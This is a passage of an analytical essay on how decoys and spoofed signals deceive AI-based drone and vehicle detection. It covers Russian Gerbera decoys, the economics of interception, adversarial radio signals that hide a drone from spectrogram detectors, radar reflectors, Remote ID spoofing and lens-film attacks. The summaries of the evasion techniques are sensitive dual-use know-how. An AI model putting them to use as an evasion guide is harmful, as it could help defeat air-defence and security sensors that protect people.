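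The author has seen deception work on people. In January 2025, he made a fake radio call from a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk, and Russian soldiers came out to check the trench he claimed to be in. But he describes the effect on classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". He also founded Fog Defence, which develops electronic decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

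Retraining can end the period in which decoys fool the detector only if the enemy finds out which targets were fake, for instance by inspecting wrecks or filming the site after a strike. The camera must also be able to see some difference between real and fake targets. Suppose, in the earlier example, that wheel tracks are visible beside 16 of the 20 real launchers but only 3 of the 30 replicas. A retrained model could give objects with tracks a score of 0.84 (16 of 19) and those without a score of 0.13 (4 of 31). At a threshold of 0.5, it would report 16 launchers and 3 replicas and miss 4 launchers. This is much better than a model that cannot separate them, but the improvement lasts only until the side using the replicas starts making tracks beside them, which it can do by driving a lorry past.

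The owner of the real launchers could also brush away the launchers' tracks so that the retrained model mistakes them for replicas. A real target can copy any visible feature that a model learns to associate with fakes. Soldiers already deceive human pilots in this way by playing dead.

Experience with decoy drones suggests that some deceptions keep working for years. The essay notes that Russia has launched unarmed decoys since 2024 with a radar signature close to that of its armed drones. Ukraine has long known about these decoys, but operators cannot tell from that knowledge alone whether a particular drone on the screen is one of them. The essay's prediction that deceptions will work only briefly fits replicas with a visible flaw much better than ones that match the original in everything the sensor measures.

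The claim about computing capacity is plausible only for some systems. Many detectors do as much work on an empty field as on a crowded one, so extra decoys would mainly add work for the tracker and the analysts. In one of the TrackFlood tests, about 88 false boxes per frame roughly tripled processing time on the small computer. A hundred decoys in view of one camera might slow that computer by a similar amount, although steady real objects would leave fewer abandoned tracks than flickering phantom ones.

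The more a decoy costs, the more it matters that it works only for a short time. According to the essay, high-end inflatable vehicles cost $10,000 to $100,000, while a basic attack drone costs $400 without its explosive or special sensors. An inflatable tank that deceives only the first few drones is therefore a poor way to use up the enemy's drones, though it may still be worth its price if it saves a real tank. A mannequin on a scrapped car could be worth setting up even if it wastes only one drone.

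## Decoy drones and the cost of responding to them

Unlike a roadside dummy, a decoy drone flies at the enemy's defences, usually alongside armed drones or missiles. Crews on the ground must either shoot at it or let it pass, and both choices can be expensive.

Flying decoys are older than cheap drones. The American company Raytheon builds the ADM-160 MALD, a small unmanned jet that a fighter or bomber releases in flight. Its first version carried equipment to imitate anything from a B-52 bomber to an F-117 stealth aircraft on radar. Ukraine's air force has used MALDs since 2023, sending them with Storm Shadow cruise missiles so that Russian crews fire at the decoys. A MALD cost about $322,000 in 2015. An air force can justify that price to protect a cruise missile, but it can hardly afford to send hundreds in a night.

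### Russia's foam and wooden decoys

Russia's unarmed decoys, in use since 2024, are much cheaper, and it launches them in large numbers. The two main types are the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. They fly among Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that crash into their targets and explode. Russia now builds Shaheds under the name Geran. According to War on the Rocks, both decoys carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back towards the radar and gives them an echo like a Shahed's. ABC News' *Operation False Target*, an Associated Press investigation, reports that one factory in the Alabuga economic zone in Tatarstan builds both the decoys and the armed drones.

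Decoy drones are meant to saturate air defences by presenting more targets than the defenders can track or shoot down. *Drone Saturation*, from the US think tank CSIS, explains that armed Shaheds already serve this purpose. Decoys do it for less money. An assessment in Kyiv Post says decoys also tire the defending crews. In one attack near Kyiv, dozens of Parodiya decoys circled over the region to create the illusion of a massed attack, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister.

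Estimates of the share of drones that are decoys have fallen since late 2024. The table combines the Kyiv Post assessment with figures from the air-war monitor of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, and from *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026).

| Period | Drones launched | Share of decoys | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
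| September–November 2024 | Not given | As many as 50–60% | Kyiv Post |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 38% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 40% | Anokhin |
| March 2026 | 6,462 | 37% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 35% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |

Differing definitions explain some of the variation. The foundation's March figures group Gerberas with Shaheds, whereas its December figures count the Gerbera as the main type of decoy. If the March label is accurate, the December definition would have put March's decoy share above 37 per cent. The counts also depend on Ukraine identifying drones that Russia built to be hard to identify. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* estimated that only about a third of the drones launched each day were Shahed-136s, but called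 the figure extremely uncertain.

Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* reports that Russia plans to produce about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026, which would make decoys 45 per cent of the total. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, has published similar totals. It put Russia's order for the year at more than 100,000 drones and called it a systematic bet on exhausting Ukraine's air defence, according to Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026). In October it put output at 10,000 drones a month, according to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026).

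Lenta.ru's *На СВО применили более 100 тысяч российских «Гербер»* (2026) quotes a representative of a Russian company as saying that Russia had used more than 100,000 Gerberas by July 2026, which is harder to believe. Russia launched a record 8,150 long-range drones in May 2026, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's HUR reveals size of Russia's Geran attack drone stockpile*. Even if 40 per cent of these were Gerberas, Russia would have needed more than 30 months at that pace to use 100,000. The claim might be true if it includes Gerberas that flew other missions. UNITED24 Media reports that Russia also uses them to gather electronic intelligence and to carry small attack drones.

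### What each side pays

The price estimates are rough. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* lists estimates ranging from $20,000 to $80,000 for a Shahed and notes that all of them are based on observations from early in the war. The average cost of interceptor drones comes from an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026).

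| Item | Unit cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gerbera | $2,000–3,000 | Frontliner |
| Gerbera or Parodiya | Under $10,000 | War on the Rocks |
| Shahed-136 | $50,000–70,000 | Frontliner |
| Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 | War on the Rocks |
| Ukrainian interceptor drones, average | Up to $3,000 | Euromaidan Press |
| Western surface-to-air missile | Several hundred thousand to several million dollars | War on the Rocks |

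If each shot has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the decoy and the crew keeps firing until it falls, the crew will need 1.25 shots on average. With $500,000 missiles, the average cost is $625,000, or 250 times the price of a $2,500 Gerbera decoy. With $2,500 interceptor drones, it is $3,125, or 25 per cent more than the price of the decoy.

Cheap interceptors have thus removed most of the decoy's financial advantage where they are effective. They accounted for about a third of the drones that Ukraine intercepted in February 2026, according to Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIV*. One model, the P1-Sun, shot down more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones between the start of that year and late April. But decoys can still divert interceptors from armed drones.

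### Ukraine's decoys and Russia's mock missiles

Ukraine uses the same tactic against Russia. A Ukrainian commander says in a CNN report, as retold by the news site Dagens, that his forces have sent hundreds of decoys in formations where only some of the drones carry explosives. Some of the decoys have jet engines and resemble cruise or ballistic missiles on radar. They are meant to use up Russian interceptor missiles and to make Russian crews switch on their radars, which reveals the radars' positions.

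A newer decoy, Spectr, has the same two purposes. The Vietnamese news site Soha, citing Defence Blog, reports that Spectr can look up to 20 times larger on radar than it is. War on the Rocks presents Spectr as a Ukrainian product, but Soha describes it as a British design. Soha also says that Ukraine's forces are still testing it, so its effect in combat is unproven.

Russia also fits some Shahed attack drones with mock-ups of the R-60, a heat-seeking missile for shooting down aircraft. According to Beskrestnov, cited in Adevărul's *Shahed-uri momeală prin care Rusia încearcă să păcălească apărarea ucraineană*, the mock-ups are meant to intimidate Ukrainian air crews and attract the attention of interceptor teams. The bluff can work because other Shaheds carry real R-60s. Dagens reports that drones with this modification were first seen in December 2025.

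Unlike a Gerbera, a Shahed with a mock missile may still have its own warhead, so shooting it down is not necessarily a waste. But crews may target it first, sending several interceptors because it seems able to shoot back, while ordinary Shaheds fly past. A camera may not help much, because a good mock-up has the same outline as the missile. Beskrestnov says that Ukraine needs to find ways to tell mock missiles from real ones.

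### What a camera could add

An air-defence radar mainly measures an object's position, speed and echo strength. A Luneburg lens strengthens the echo without changing the drone's size or shape, so a decoy that matches a Shahed on radar can still look different on camera.

A vision model could compare the drones' outlines and sizes, but the differences may be small. The Gerbera-2, an enlarged version of the decoy, is 2.6 metres long with a wingspan of 3 metres, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua gives the jet-powered Geran-4 a length of 3.5 metres and the same wingspan. A model could not tell the two apart by width from straight ahead, but a side view would show that the Geran-4 is 0.9 metres longer.

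Whether a camera can resolve that difference depends on the distance. A zoom camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 2-degree field of view covers a width of about 175 metres at 5 kilometres, or 11 pixels per metre. The difference in length is about 10 pixels at that distance and 5 pixels at 10 kilometres. To turn pixels into metres, the model needs the distance to the drone, which a radar can supply.

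Speed is a more useful clue for some types. The Geran-4 cruises at 350 to 500 kilometres an hour, according to LB.ua, while the propeller-driven Geran-1 reaches at most 185. Jets made up about 44 per cent of the drones Russia launched in November 2026, according to *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, a compilation by the anonymous analyst Owl Insight (2026). In the week from 22 to 28 November, they made up nearly 60 per cent (1,126 of just over 1,900), according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

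If 35 per cent of that week's drones were decoys and no decoys were jets, about 670 of the roughly 785 slower drones would have been decoys. A defender could then treat every fast drone as armed, but would still have to find about 115 armed drones among the slower ones. Speed would become a less useful clue if Russia introduced jet-powered decoys like Ukraine's.

A thermal camera could show how much heat a drone's engine gives off. A jet's exhaust is hotter than a small piston engine's, and a light foam drone should give off less heat than a Shahed with a heavy warhead because it needs less power. But a decoy's builder could add a heat source, just as Russia adds a lens to fool radar. Neither a thermal camera nor an ordinary one can see the warhead inside the body.

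Published tests give little evidence of how well this would work. One image classifier in the survey by Dong and colleagues told three commercial drone models apart with 92.4 per cent accuracy, but these were small civilian drones, not an armed drone and a decoy built to imitate it. Another system in the survey, which used a thermal camera, had an F1 score between 0.61 and 0.88, depending on distance. The F1 score combines the share of real objects that a system finds with the share of its reports that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

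Dong and colleagues also call for more data on night-time operations and swarms. The largest swarm in one of the datasets they describe had 23 drones, whereas Russia's biggest attacks involve 600 to 1,000. Russia attacks mostly at night, when ordinary cameras record little. Thermal cameras work in the dark but often have fewer pixels. In one dataset in the survey, the thermal pictures were 320 pixels wide and the colour pictures 640. A thermal camera with the same field of view would have to be twice as close to record the same detail.

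An interceptor drone gets close enough for a clear picture, but by then the defender has already launched it. According to Air Force Times, some Russian drones also have infrared spotlights at the back, meant to blind the pilots of interceptors.

Even if a model correctly labels a drone "Gerbera", the drone may be armed, and a crew could be wrong to ignore it. Ukraine's air force spokesman warned that Gerberas can carry explosives, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. The Kyiv Post assessment puts the charge in some decoys at up to 5 kilograms, and the Gerbera-2 carries a 25-kilogram warhead. Vadym Skibitskyi, deputy head of HUR, listed the plain Gerbera, an attack version and a version with a target seeker among the drones that Russia planned to build in August 2026.

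### When a shot is worth its cost

A defender can rarely be certain that a drone is harmless, so the practical question is whether the risk justifies the price of a shot. Let p be the chance that the drone is armed, k the chance that the shot destroys it, D the damage that it would do if armed and left alone, and C the cost of the shot. Firing pays if:

p · k · D > C

The left side is the damage that the shot can be expected to prevent. Dividing by k · D gives the lowest chance of a warhead at which the shot is worthwhile:

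p > C / (k · D)

Suppose k is 80 per cent and D is $2 million. A $500,000 missile is worth firing if the chance that the drone is armed exceeds 31 per cent. For a $2,500 interceptor drone, the chance need only exceed 0.16 per cent, or about 1 in 640. A $2 million missile would not be worth firing even at a drone known to be armed, because the expected saving is only $1.6 million.

The rule also applies to decoys that might carry a small charge. If one in ten Gerberas is armed and an armed one would do $200,000 of damage, a shot at any Gerbera prevents an expected $16,000 of damage. The crew should therefore send an interceptor drone but not a missile.

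C may be higher than the missile's purchase price, because a missile fired at a drone is not available for the next cruise missile. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) reports that Russia launched 253 cruise missiles at Ukraine in July 2026 and that Ukraine intercepted only 68 per cent of them. If keeping a missile in reserve would prevent $3 million of damage later, C is $3 million, and a crew should not use the missile on any of the drones in this example. D is also hard to set, because it has to include lives as well as buildings.

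### A classifier that dismisses decoys

Suppose that 100 drones approach, 50 armed and 50 decoys, and that the crews can fire once at each. The kill chance is again 80 per cent. Each armed drone that gets through does $2 million of damage, and the decoys do none. A classifier meant to tell the two apart dismisses 90 per cent of the decoys, but also wrongly dismisses 5 per cent of the armed drones. These error rates are invented, since no public test gives real ones.

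The classifier dismisses 45 decoys and, on average, 2.5 armed drones, which saves 47.5 shots. The crews would have destroyed 80 per cent of those 2.5 armed drones, so the extra damage is:

2.5 × 0.8 × $2 million = $4 million

| | Fire at all 100 | Fire only at drones the classifier keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Shots | 100 | 52.5 |
| Armed drones that get through | 10 | 12 |
| Damage | $20 million | $24 million |
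| Damage plus shots at $500,000 each | $70 million | $50.25 million |
| Damage plus shots at $2,500 each | $20.25 million | $24.13 million |

The classifier saves 47.5 shots but adds $4 million of damage. With $500,000 missiles, the saved shots are worth $23.75 million, far more than the damage. With $2,500 interceptor drones, they are worth only about $119,000, so the damage far exceeds the savings even though the classifier is just as accurate. It breaks even when a shot costs about $84,000 ($4 million divided by 47.5).

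The firing rule leads to the same conclusion. About 5 per cent of the dismissed drones (2.5 of 47.5) are armed, which is well below the 31 per cent needed to justify a missile but far above the 0.16 per cent needed to justify an interceptor drone. A defender with cheap interceptor drones should therefore fire them even at drones that are very probably decoys.

Ukraine's results fit this reasoning, though they do not prove that its crews follow it. In the last full week of November 2026, Ukraine reported that it had shot down or jammed 91 per cent of the slower drones, which included the decoys, and 77 per cent of the jet-powered ones. It is unlikely to have reached 91 per cent if it left most decoys alone.

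### How the attacker can change the result

An attacker who suspects that the defender ignores foam drones can raise the 5 per cent error rate by putting warheads in them. Russia already has an armed Gerbera, although nobody has shown that it built this version to deceive a classifier.

A classifier that dismisses a share m of the armed drones saves 45 + 50m shots and adds $80 million × m of damage. The table shows the defender's gain or loss compared with firing at everything.

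| Armed drones dismissed | Shots saved | Extra damage | Result with $500,000 missiles | Result with $2,500 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 | $4 million | Gain of $19.75 million | Loss of $3.9 million |
| 20% | 55 | $16 million | Gain of $11.5 million | Loss of $15.9 million |
| 40% | 65 | $32 million | Gain of $0.5 million | Loss of $31.8 million |
| 50% | 70 | $40 million | Loss of $5 million | Loss of $39.8 million |
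| 90% | 90 | $72 million | Loss of $27 million | Loss of $71.8 million |

With missiles, the classifier saves money only if it dismisses fewer than about 41 per cent of armed drones. In the last row, it dismisses armed drones as often as decoys, so it can no longer tell them apart. With cheap interceptors, it would save money only if it dismissed fewer than about 0.14 per cent of armed drones, or 1 in 710, and a small change to the armed drones could push the rate above that limit.

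A rise in the error rate matters most if the defender does not notice it. A test on last month's drones would still show 5 per cent. Crews could detect the rise by firing at a random sample of the dismissed drones and checking the wreckage for warheads, though that would give up part of the saving.

An attacker can also send more decoys without changing the armed drones. Suppose the defender has only $500,000 missiles and no classifier. With 50 armed drones and 50 decoys, each drone has a 50 per cent chance of being armed, and the missiles cost less than the damage they prevent. With 110 decoys, the chance falls to 31 per cent, and the missiles cost as much as the damage they prevent. The extra 60 decoys, at $2,500 each, would cost the attacker $150,000, less than a third of the price of one missile. A classifier with the original error rates would make firing worthwhile again, because about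 81 per cent of the drones it kept as targets would be armed.

### When there are not enough interceptors

The examples so far assume that the defender can fire one shot at every drone, but attackers use saturation to make that impossible. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group, argues that the attacker can almost always send more threats than the defender can afford to stop. Ukraine's national stock of cheap interceptors may not be the limit, since Euromaidan Press reports that the country can make two to three times as many as it needs. But a single site can still run short of interceptors, or of crews to fly them, when hundreds of drones arrive in one night.

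Suppose the crews can fire at only 60 of the original 100 drones. If they choose targets at random, they will fire at 30 armed drones and destroy 24. The other 26 armed drones will get through and do $52 million of damage.

If the crews instead fire first at the 52.5 drones that the classifier labels as armed, they destroy 38 armed drones. They can fire the remaining 7.5 shots at the rest and destroy another 0.3 on average. About 11.7 armed drones then get through and do $23.4 million of damage, less than half as much as before.

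A classifier can therefore be worth having even with $2,500 interceptors, as long as crews use it to decide which drones to shoot first rather than which to ignore. When few drones arrive, crews can still fire at all of them, so the classifier's mistakes do little harm.

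## Spoofed radio, radar and light signals

A camera can help tell armed drones from decoys only while it points at them. A zoom camera with a 2-degree field of view covers 1/180 of the horizon at a time, so another sensor usually has to direct it. Military + Aerospace Electronics' *Why counter-drone systems need to detect what they don't recognize* describes counter-drone systems in which radio sensors pick up the signals between a drone and its controller, radar tracks the drone, and cameras let operators see it. A false radio or radar signal can therefore mislead a video system without changing the video, by turning the camera towards empty sky while a real drone arrives from elsewhere.

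Software often turns radio and radar data into images and searches them with the same kinds of detector used on video. An adversary can attack the model by adding a signal computed to make it err, although a trained person looking at the same image might still find the drone. The adversary can also deceive the sensor itself, for instance by sending a radar a false echo of an aircraft that does not exist. The radar measures that echo correctly, so a person reading the screen has no more reason to doubt it than to doubt a real one. Retraining the model can help against a computed signal, but it is of little use against a perfect false echo or a perfect replica.

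### How a radio signal becomes a picture

A radio receiver records a signal as a series of numbers that describe the wave's strength and phase over time. Software cuts the series into short pieces and uses a Fourier transform to calculate each piece's strength at each frequency. The results, placed side by side, form a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and brightness showing signal strength. A drone transmits in short bursts within a limited band, so its signal appears as bright rectangles, and a detector can draw boxes around them as it would around vehicles. *Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system* (2026) cites accuracies above 95 per cent for networks that classify drones from spectrograms.

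Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, attacked a system at Ben-Gurion University in Israel that detects drones from spectrograms of radio signals. Each spectrogram was 1,024 pixels on each side and covered about 8.5 milliseconds. They trained five detectors (YOLOv5, YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv11 and Faster R-CNN) to recognise four models of DJI drone.

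Many earlier attacks on radio classifiers changed the pixels of the spectrogram, but nobody can transmit a pixel. An attacker can only transmit another radio wave, which adds to the drone's wave at the receiver's antenna. If the drone's signal has amplitude A in one cell of the spectrogram and the added signal has amplitude B, the combined power in that cell is:

A² + B² + 2AB cos φ

Here φ is the phase difference between the two waves. Depending on φ, an added signal with a tenth of the drone's power could raise the power in the cell by 73 per cent or lower it by 53 per cent. The attacker cannot control φ without extremely precise timing. Reflections from walls and small frequency differences between transmitters cause further errors. Pixel changes that fool the detector on a computer may therefore be impossible to produce with a transmitter.

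Gazit and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the added signal itself. Their program used the same gradient method as the makers of printed patches, but adjusted the signal instead of pixels. The signal was short and repeated continuously. During the computation, the program shifted it in time at random, so that it would work without being synchronised with the drone. The program minimised:

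L = L_evade + 2 · L_protect

L_evade is high when the detector gives the target drone a high confidence score. L_protect is high when the scores for other drones change. Without L_protect, the attack might hide every drone at once, which an operator could mistake for jamming or a broken receiver and investigate.

### What the added signal hid

The team first added the signals to recordings on a computer, at a tenth of the drone's average power. The table gives the range of average precision across the five detectors when the target was a Mavic 2 Zoom.

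| What the attacker had | Target drone | Other drones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90–0.98 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Random noise | 0.90–0.98 | 0.97–0.99 |
| The detector itself | 0–0.08 | 0.81–0.96 |
| Substitutes for all five designs | 0.23–0.54 | 0.92–0.97 |
| A substitute for the same design | 0.35–0.62 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Substitutes for the other four designs | 0.33–0.64 | 0.94–0.98 |

The noise had almost no effect, so the shape of the computed signal must have caused the misses. Results varied more for the other three drones. With substitutes for all five designs, the attack left the Mavic Pro's average precision at 0.90 or more on two detectors but cut it to 0.23 on another.

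In the over-the-air test, Gazit and colleagues transmitted the signal computed on substitutes for all five designs. The Mavic 2 Zoom was 3, 5 or 7 metres from the receiving antenna in an office, while the other three drones also transmitted. The team counted a signal as missed if the detector drew no accurate box around it with a confidence of at least 0.4. The ranges cover the three distances.

| Detector | Target missed, no attack | Target missed, attack | Others missed, no attack | Others missed, attack |
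|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.9–3.0% | 100% | 2.1–3.6% | 6.5–6.8% |
| YOLOv8 | 0.2–1.3% | 99.5–100% | 2.8–11.0% | 2.9–13.6% |
| YOLOv9 | 0.7–9.6% | 71.5–100% | 1.1–2.3% | 3.4–12.3% |
| YOLOv11 | 0.4–3.0% | 100% | 3.9–12.3% | 5.1–18.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9–7.6% | 87.5–90.7% | 9.4–14.7% | 3.3–6.9% |

The detectors missed nearly all of the target drone's signals but still found most of those from other drones. The miss rate for the other drones rose by at most 12 percentage points. For Faster R-CNN, it fell during the attack, so some of these differences probably come from the recordings and not from the added signal.

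Printed patches usually work less well in physical tests than in digital ones, but this attack seems to have worked better. The change of measure may be part of the reason, because average precision counts low-scoring boxes that a fixed threshold of 0.4 discards.

The test conditions were very different from those at an airfield. The drones were idling a few metres from the antenna, and the target stayed on one channel. The ratio between a drone's signal and one from a separate transmitter would change as the drone flew. The team had substitutes for every detector design it attacked over the air, so the near-total misses are weak evidence of how the attack would work against a detector of unknown design. The team also did not transmit random noise as a control, so the only evidence that noise of the same strength would have failed comes from the computer test.

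This attack deceives the model, but the drone's own signal is still in the spectrogram at about ten times the power of the added one. An analyst would probably see it, though Gazit and colleagues did not test this. If an adversary doesn't need a radio link, it is simpler to fly the drone on a programmed route without transmitting. Radio sensors that only listen can't classify such a drone, because they depend on it emitting a recognisable signal, as Military + Aerospace Electronics' *Why drone detection is becoming a spectrum intelligence problem* points out.

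### Reflectors and recorded radar pulses

A radar sends out pulses and listens for echoes. It works out the distance R from the time t that an echo takes to return, and the strength of the echo P depends on the object and the distance:

R = c · t / 2

P ∝ σ / R⁴

Here c is the speed of light and σ is the object's radar cross section, the silhouette area of a metal ball that would return the same echo. The cross section depends on shape and material as well as size, so a small object can return a very strong echo.

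A corner reflector makes an object look bigger to radar but does not change its measured position. It has three metal plates at right angles, like the inside corner of a box, which bounce an incoming wave back in the direction it came from. Zhang and colleagues at RAND put the radar cross section of a reflector about 30 centimetres wide at 500 square metres, the same as that of a ball about 25 metres across. The lenses on Russia's decoy drones serve the same purpose.

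An electronic device can create false radar echoes by recording the radar's pulse and sending back a copy. Each microsecond of delay before sending the copy adds 150 metres to the distance the radar measures. Radars measure speed from the slight change in frequency that movement causes, so the device can also fake a speed by shifting the copy's frequency. Several copies with different delays look like several aircraft.

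Such a device can also pull a radar's track away from a real aircraft. It first returns a strong copy on top of the true echo, then gradually increases the delay so that the radar follows the copy. When the device stops transmitting, the radar has no echo at the position it is tracking. Jia and colleagues achieved much the same with false boxes in video, but this older trick also works on radars that use no learned model. An operator watching the radar screen would see the same false movement as the software. A camera could expose the trick by showing no aircraft at the reported position, if the weather and distance would allow it to see one there.

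### RAND's test on radar images

The RAND team tested reflectors against synthetic aperture radar, which combines the echoes it collects along an aircraft's path into one detailed image of the ground. Strongly reflecting objects look bright in these images. The radar works at night and can penetrate vegetation, but its images are so hard to read that armies have a strong reason to use software to interpret them. According to Zhang and colleagues, the usual approach is to treat the images as greyscale photographs and run ordinary image recognition on them.

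Researchers trained a RetinaNet detector to find ten types of military vehicle in radar images, then added the simulated echo of a 30-centimetre reflector. The vehicles had been cut out of one set of radar images and pasted into larger scenes.

| Test images | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
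| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

The score that fell to 32 per cent counts both missed vehicles and vehicles identified as the wrong type as errors. The published figures do not separate the two, so the drop does not show that the detector missed nearly half the vehicles. The team also searched for the best positions for three reflectors in a few images. The reflectors worked best close together around a single vehicle, so an army would need a set for every vehicle it wanted to protect.

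Retraining restored almost the whole score, which shows that the reflector had left enough of each vehicle visible for detection. The original detector had not been trained on vehicles with a bright spot in the middle. Zhang and colleagues expect that a large enough reflector could hide the vehicle completely. The image would then contain no information about the vehicle for retraining or a skilled analyst to recover.

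Retraining could also make the model mistake a reflector standing alone in a field for a vehicle, because it has learned to expect bright spots on vehicles. Testing it on vehicles with reflectors would not reveal this error. Even without the error, reflectors are a doubtful way to hide a vehicle, because bright spots in radar images often come from man-made objects and may prompt the defender to send a camera.

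Zhang and colleagues did not test devices that transmit false echoes, but they reasoned that an enemy could use one to put false information anywhere in the radar image and so hide objects from both people and software. They saw no sense in using such a device to add a pattern that fools only AI. The enemy would, however, have to track the radar's position very accurately.

### Drones that exist only as broadcasts

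The United States and the European Union require many civilian drones to broadcast Remote ID, a message that anyone nearby can receive over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. According to *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), the US version must include an identity, the positions of the drone and its control station, the drone's speed and the time. A receiver can show all this on a map even when the drone is out of sight.

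The rules for drone broadcasts do not require proof that a message is true. *TBRD* (Veara, Moy and colleagues, 2025) describes how an adversary could record the broadcasts of a law-abiding drone and replay them near a stadium during a flight ban, which would raise a false alarm and incriminate the drone's owner. The paper also describes a smuggler whose drone broadcasts a copied identity as it approaches a prison, so it looks legitimate and the guards hesitate to stop it.

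False broadcasts can also hide a real drone. Nozomi Networks, a security company that sells equipment to detect such attacks, warns in *Open Drone ID* that a flood of fake drones can make a real one hard to identify. Its researchers also found flaws in a commercial receiver that could make it drop a real drone's messages and show a false location instead, according to Industrial Cyber's *Nozomi Networks detects three vulnerabilities in BlueMark DroneScout ds230 Remote ID receiver*. Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI* reports flaws in the drones themselves that let users change a drone's serial number or override the functions authorities use to track it.

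These attacks can delay the detection of a real drone by diverting a camera to false targets, without acting on the camera itself. If an operator points a zoom camera at each of 20 false drones for 10 seconds, the checks take 200 seconds, during which a real drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 5.6 kilometres.

Høffer, Herlev and colleagues (2024), in *Extended Reception Coverage and Spoofing Localization of Direct Remote ID*, used a single device to spoof drone broadcasts at Hans Christian Andersen Airport in Denmark, in a demonstration isolated from real air traffic. They also measured how well a network of receivers could find the true source of a broadcast by comparing signal strength at each receiver. For this test, they put eight receivers along a short stretch of the airport fence and flew a drone with a transmitter, hovering for 15 seconds at each of four heights. They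 did not measure how operators reacted to spoofed broadcasts.

| Height of the drone | Mean error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 5.0 m | 17.9 m |
| 50 m | 9.2 m | 39.4 m |
| 75 m | 41.9 m | 17.8 m |
| 100 m | 13.3 m | 24.2 m |

Høffer and colleagues conclude that the error tends to grow with height, but it was three times as large at 75 metres as at 100, and four short hovers are too few to show a trend. With errors of this size, the method would detect a false position a kilometre from the transmitter, but would not reliably detect one 30 metres away.

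It might seem that a bigger lie is always easier to catch. Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues (2026), in *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power*, proved that this is not so for a large class of tests. They describe the signal strength r at a distance d, in decibels, as:

r = β − 10γ · log₁₀(d) + random variation

β depends mainly on the transmitter's power, and γ on how quickly the signal fades. A Remote ID message includes neither, so the receivers have to estimate both. As the claimed position moves farther away, the claimed distances to all the receivers become nearly equal. Adjusting β can then account for the average signal strength, and adjusting γ for much of the variation between receivers. The evidence against the claim therefore stops growing, and in some directions even a very distant false position may go undetected unless the receivers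 collect more messages.

The proof applies to tests that accept any value of γ. Suppose a drone is 300 metres from one receiver and 600 metres from another. In open air, where γ is about 2, the signal strengths differ by 6 decibels. If the drone claims to be 10 kilometres from the first receiver and 10.3 from the second, only a γ of about 47 would explain that difference. A receiver network could reject the claim because that value is implausibly high, or because, as Høffer and colleagues note, these broadcasts carry only a few hundred metres. The result is therefore more worrying for moderately false positions than for wildly false ones.

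Veara and colleagues propose adding to each message a code that only the registered drone could produce. This would stop a stranger from sending fake messages in that drone's name. But Dickerson and colleagues object that a drone with a valid key can still sign a false position.

### Light on the object and light in the lens

An attacker can change how an object looks by projecting a computed pattern of light onto it. The pattern targets the model, as a printed patch does, and a person can still recognise the object beneath it. Unlike a patch, the pattern disappears when the attacker switches off the projector.

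*Adversarial Camera Patch* (Tiliwalidi, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reviews several light-based attacks and finds them less robust than printed patterns. One uses a projector and works only at night. Another draws a laser beam across the object and suffers from aiming errors. A third uses small laser spots that work by day but lose effect in sunlight.

Projectors work poorly in daylight. A bright projector that emits 5,000 lumens and covers 20 square metres, roughly the side of a lorry, adds 250 lux. Direct sunlight provides about 100,000 lux, so the pattern would change the brightness by 0.25 per cent. Under street lighting of 10 lux, the projector's light would be 25 times as bright as the surrounding light. A laser concentrates its light on a smaller spot but is harder to aim. At 200 metres, an error of a tenth of a degree moves the spot by 35 centimetres.

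Light shone directly into the lens can drive the sensor's pixels to their maximum value, hiding whatever is behind the glare from both human viewers and detectors. This is closer to jamming than to deception, as are the infrared spotlights on some Russian drones.

Tiliwalidi and colleagues' review gives no success rates for the light attacks. In their own experiment, they altered the camera's picture without a lamp or laser by sticking a translucent strip of film on the lens. A program varied the strip's position, width, colour and transparency and used only the detector's output to improve the design, which makes this a black-box attack. The strips succeeded in 78 and 96 per cent of cases in two indoor tests and in 88 per cent outdoors. They cite a 42 per cent success rate for an earlier design that used eight small translucent patches.

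These rates show that a faint change in the picture can be enough to deceive a detector, but they do not show that a distant attacker could produce that change with light. The film stays in the same place in every frame, whereas a beam moves whenever the camera or the attacker's hand does. The attacker also has to reach the lens to apply the film. Someone who can do that could cover the camera instead, though a guard would notice a black screen much sooner than a slight tint.

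## Fabricated footage fed into a detection system

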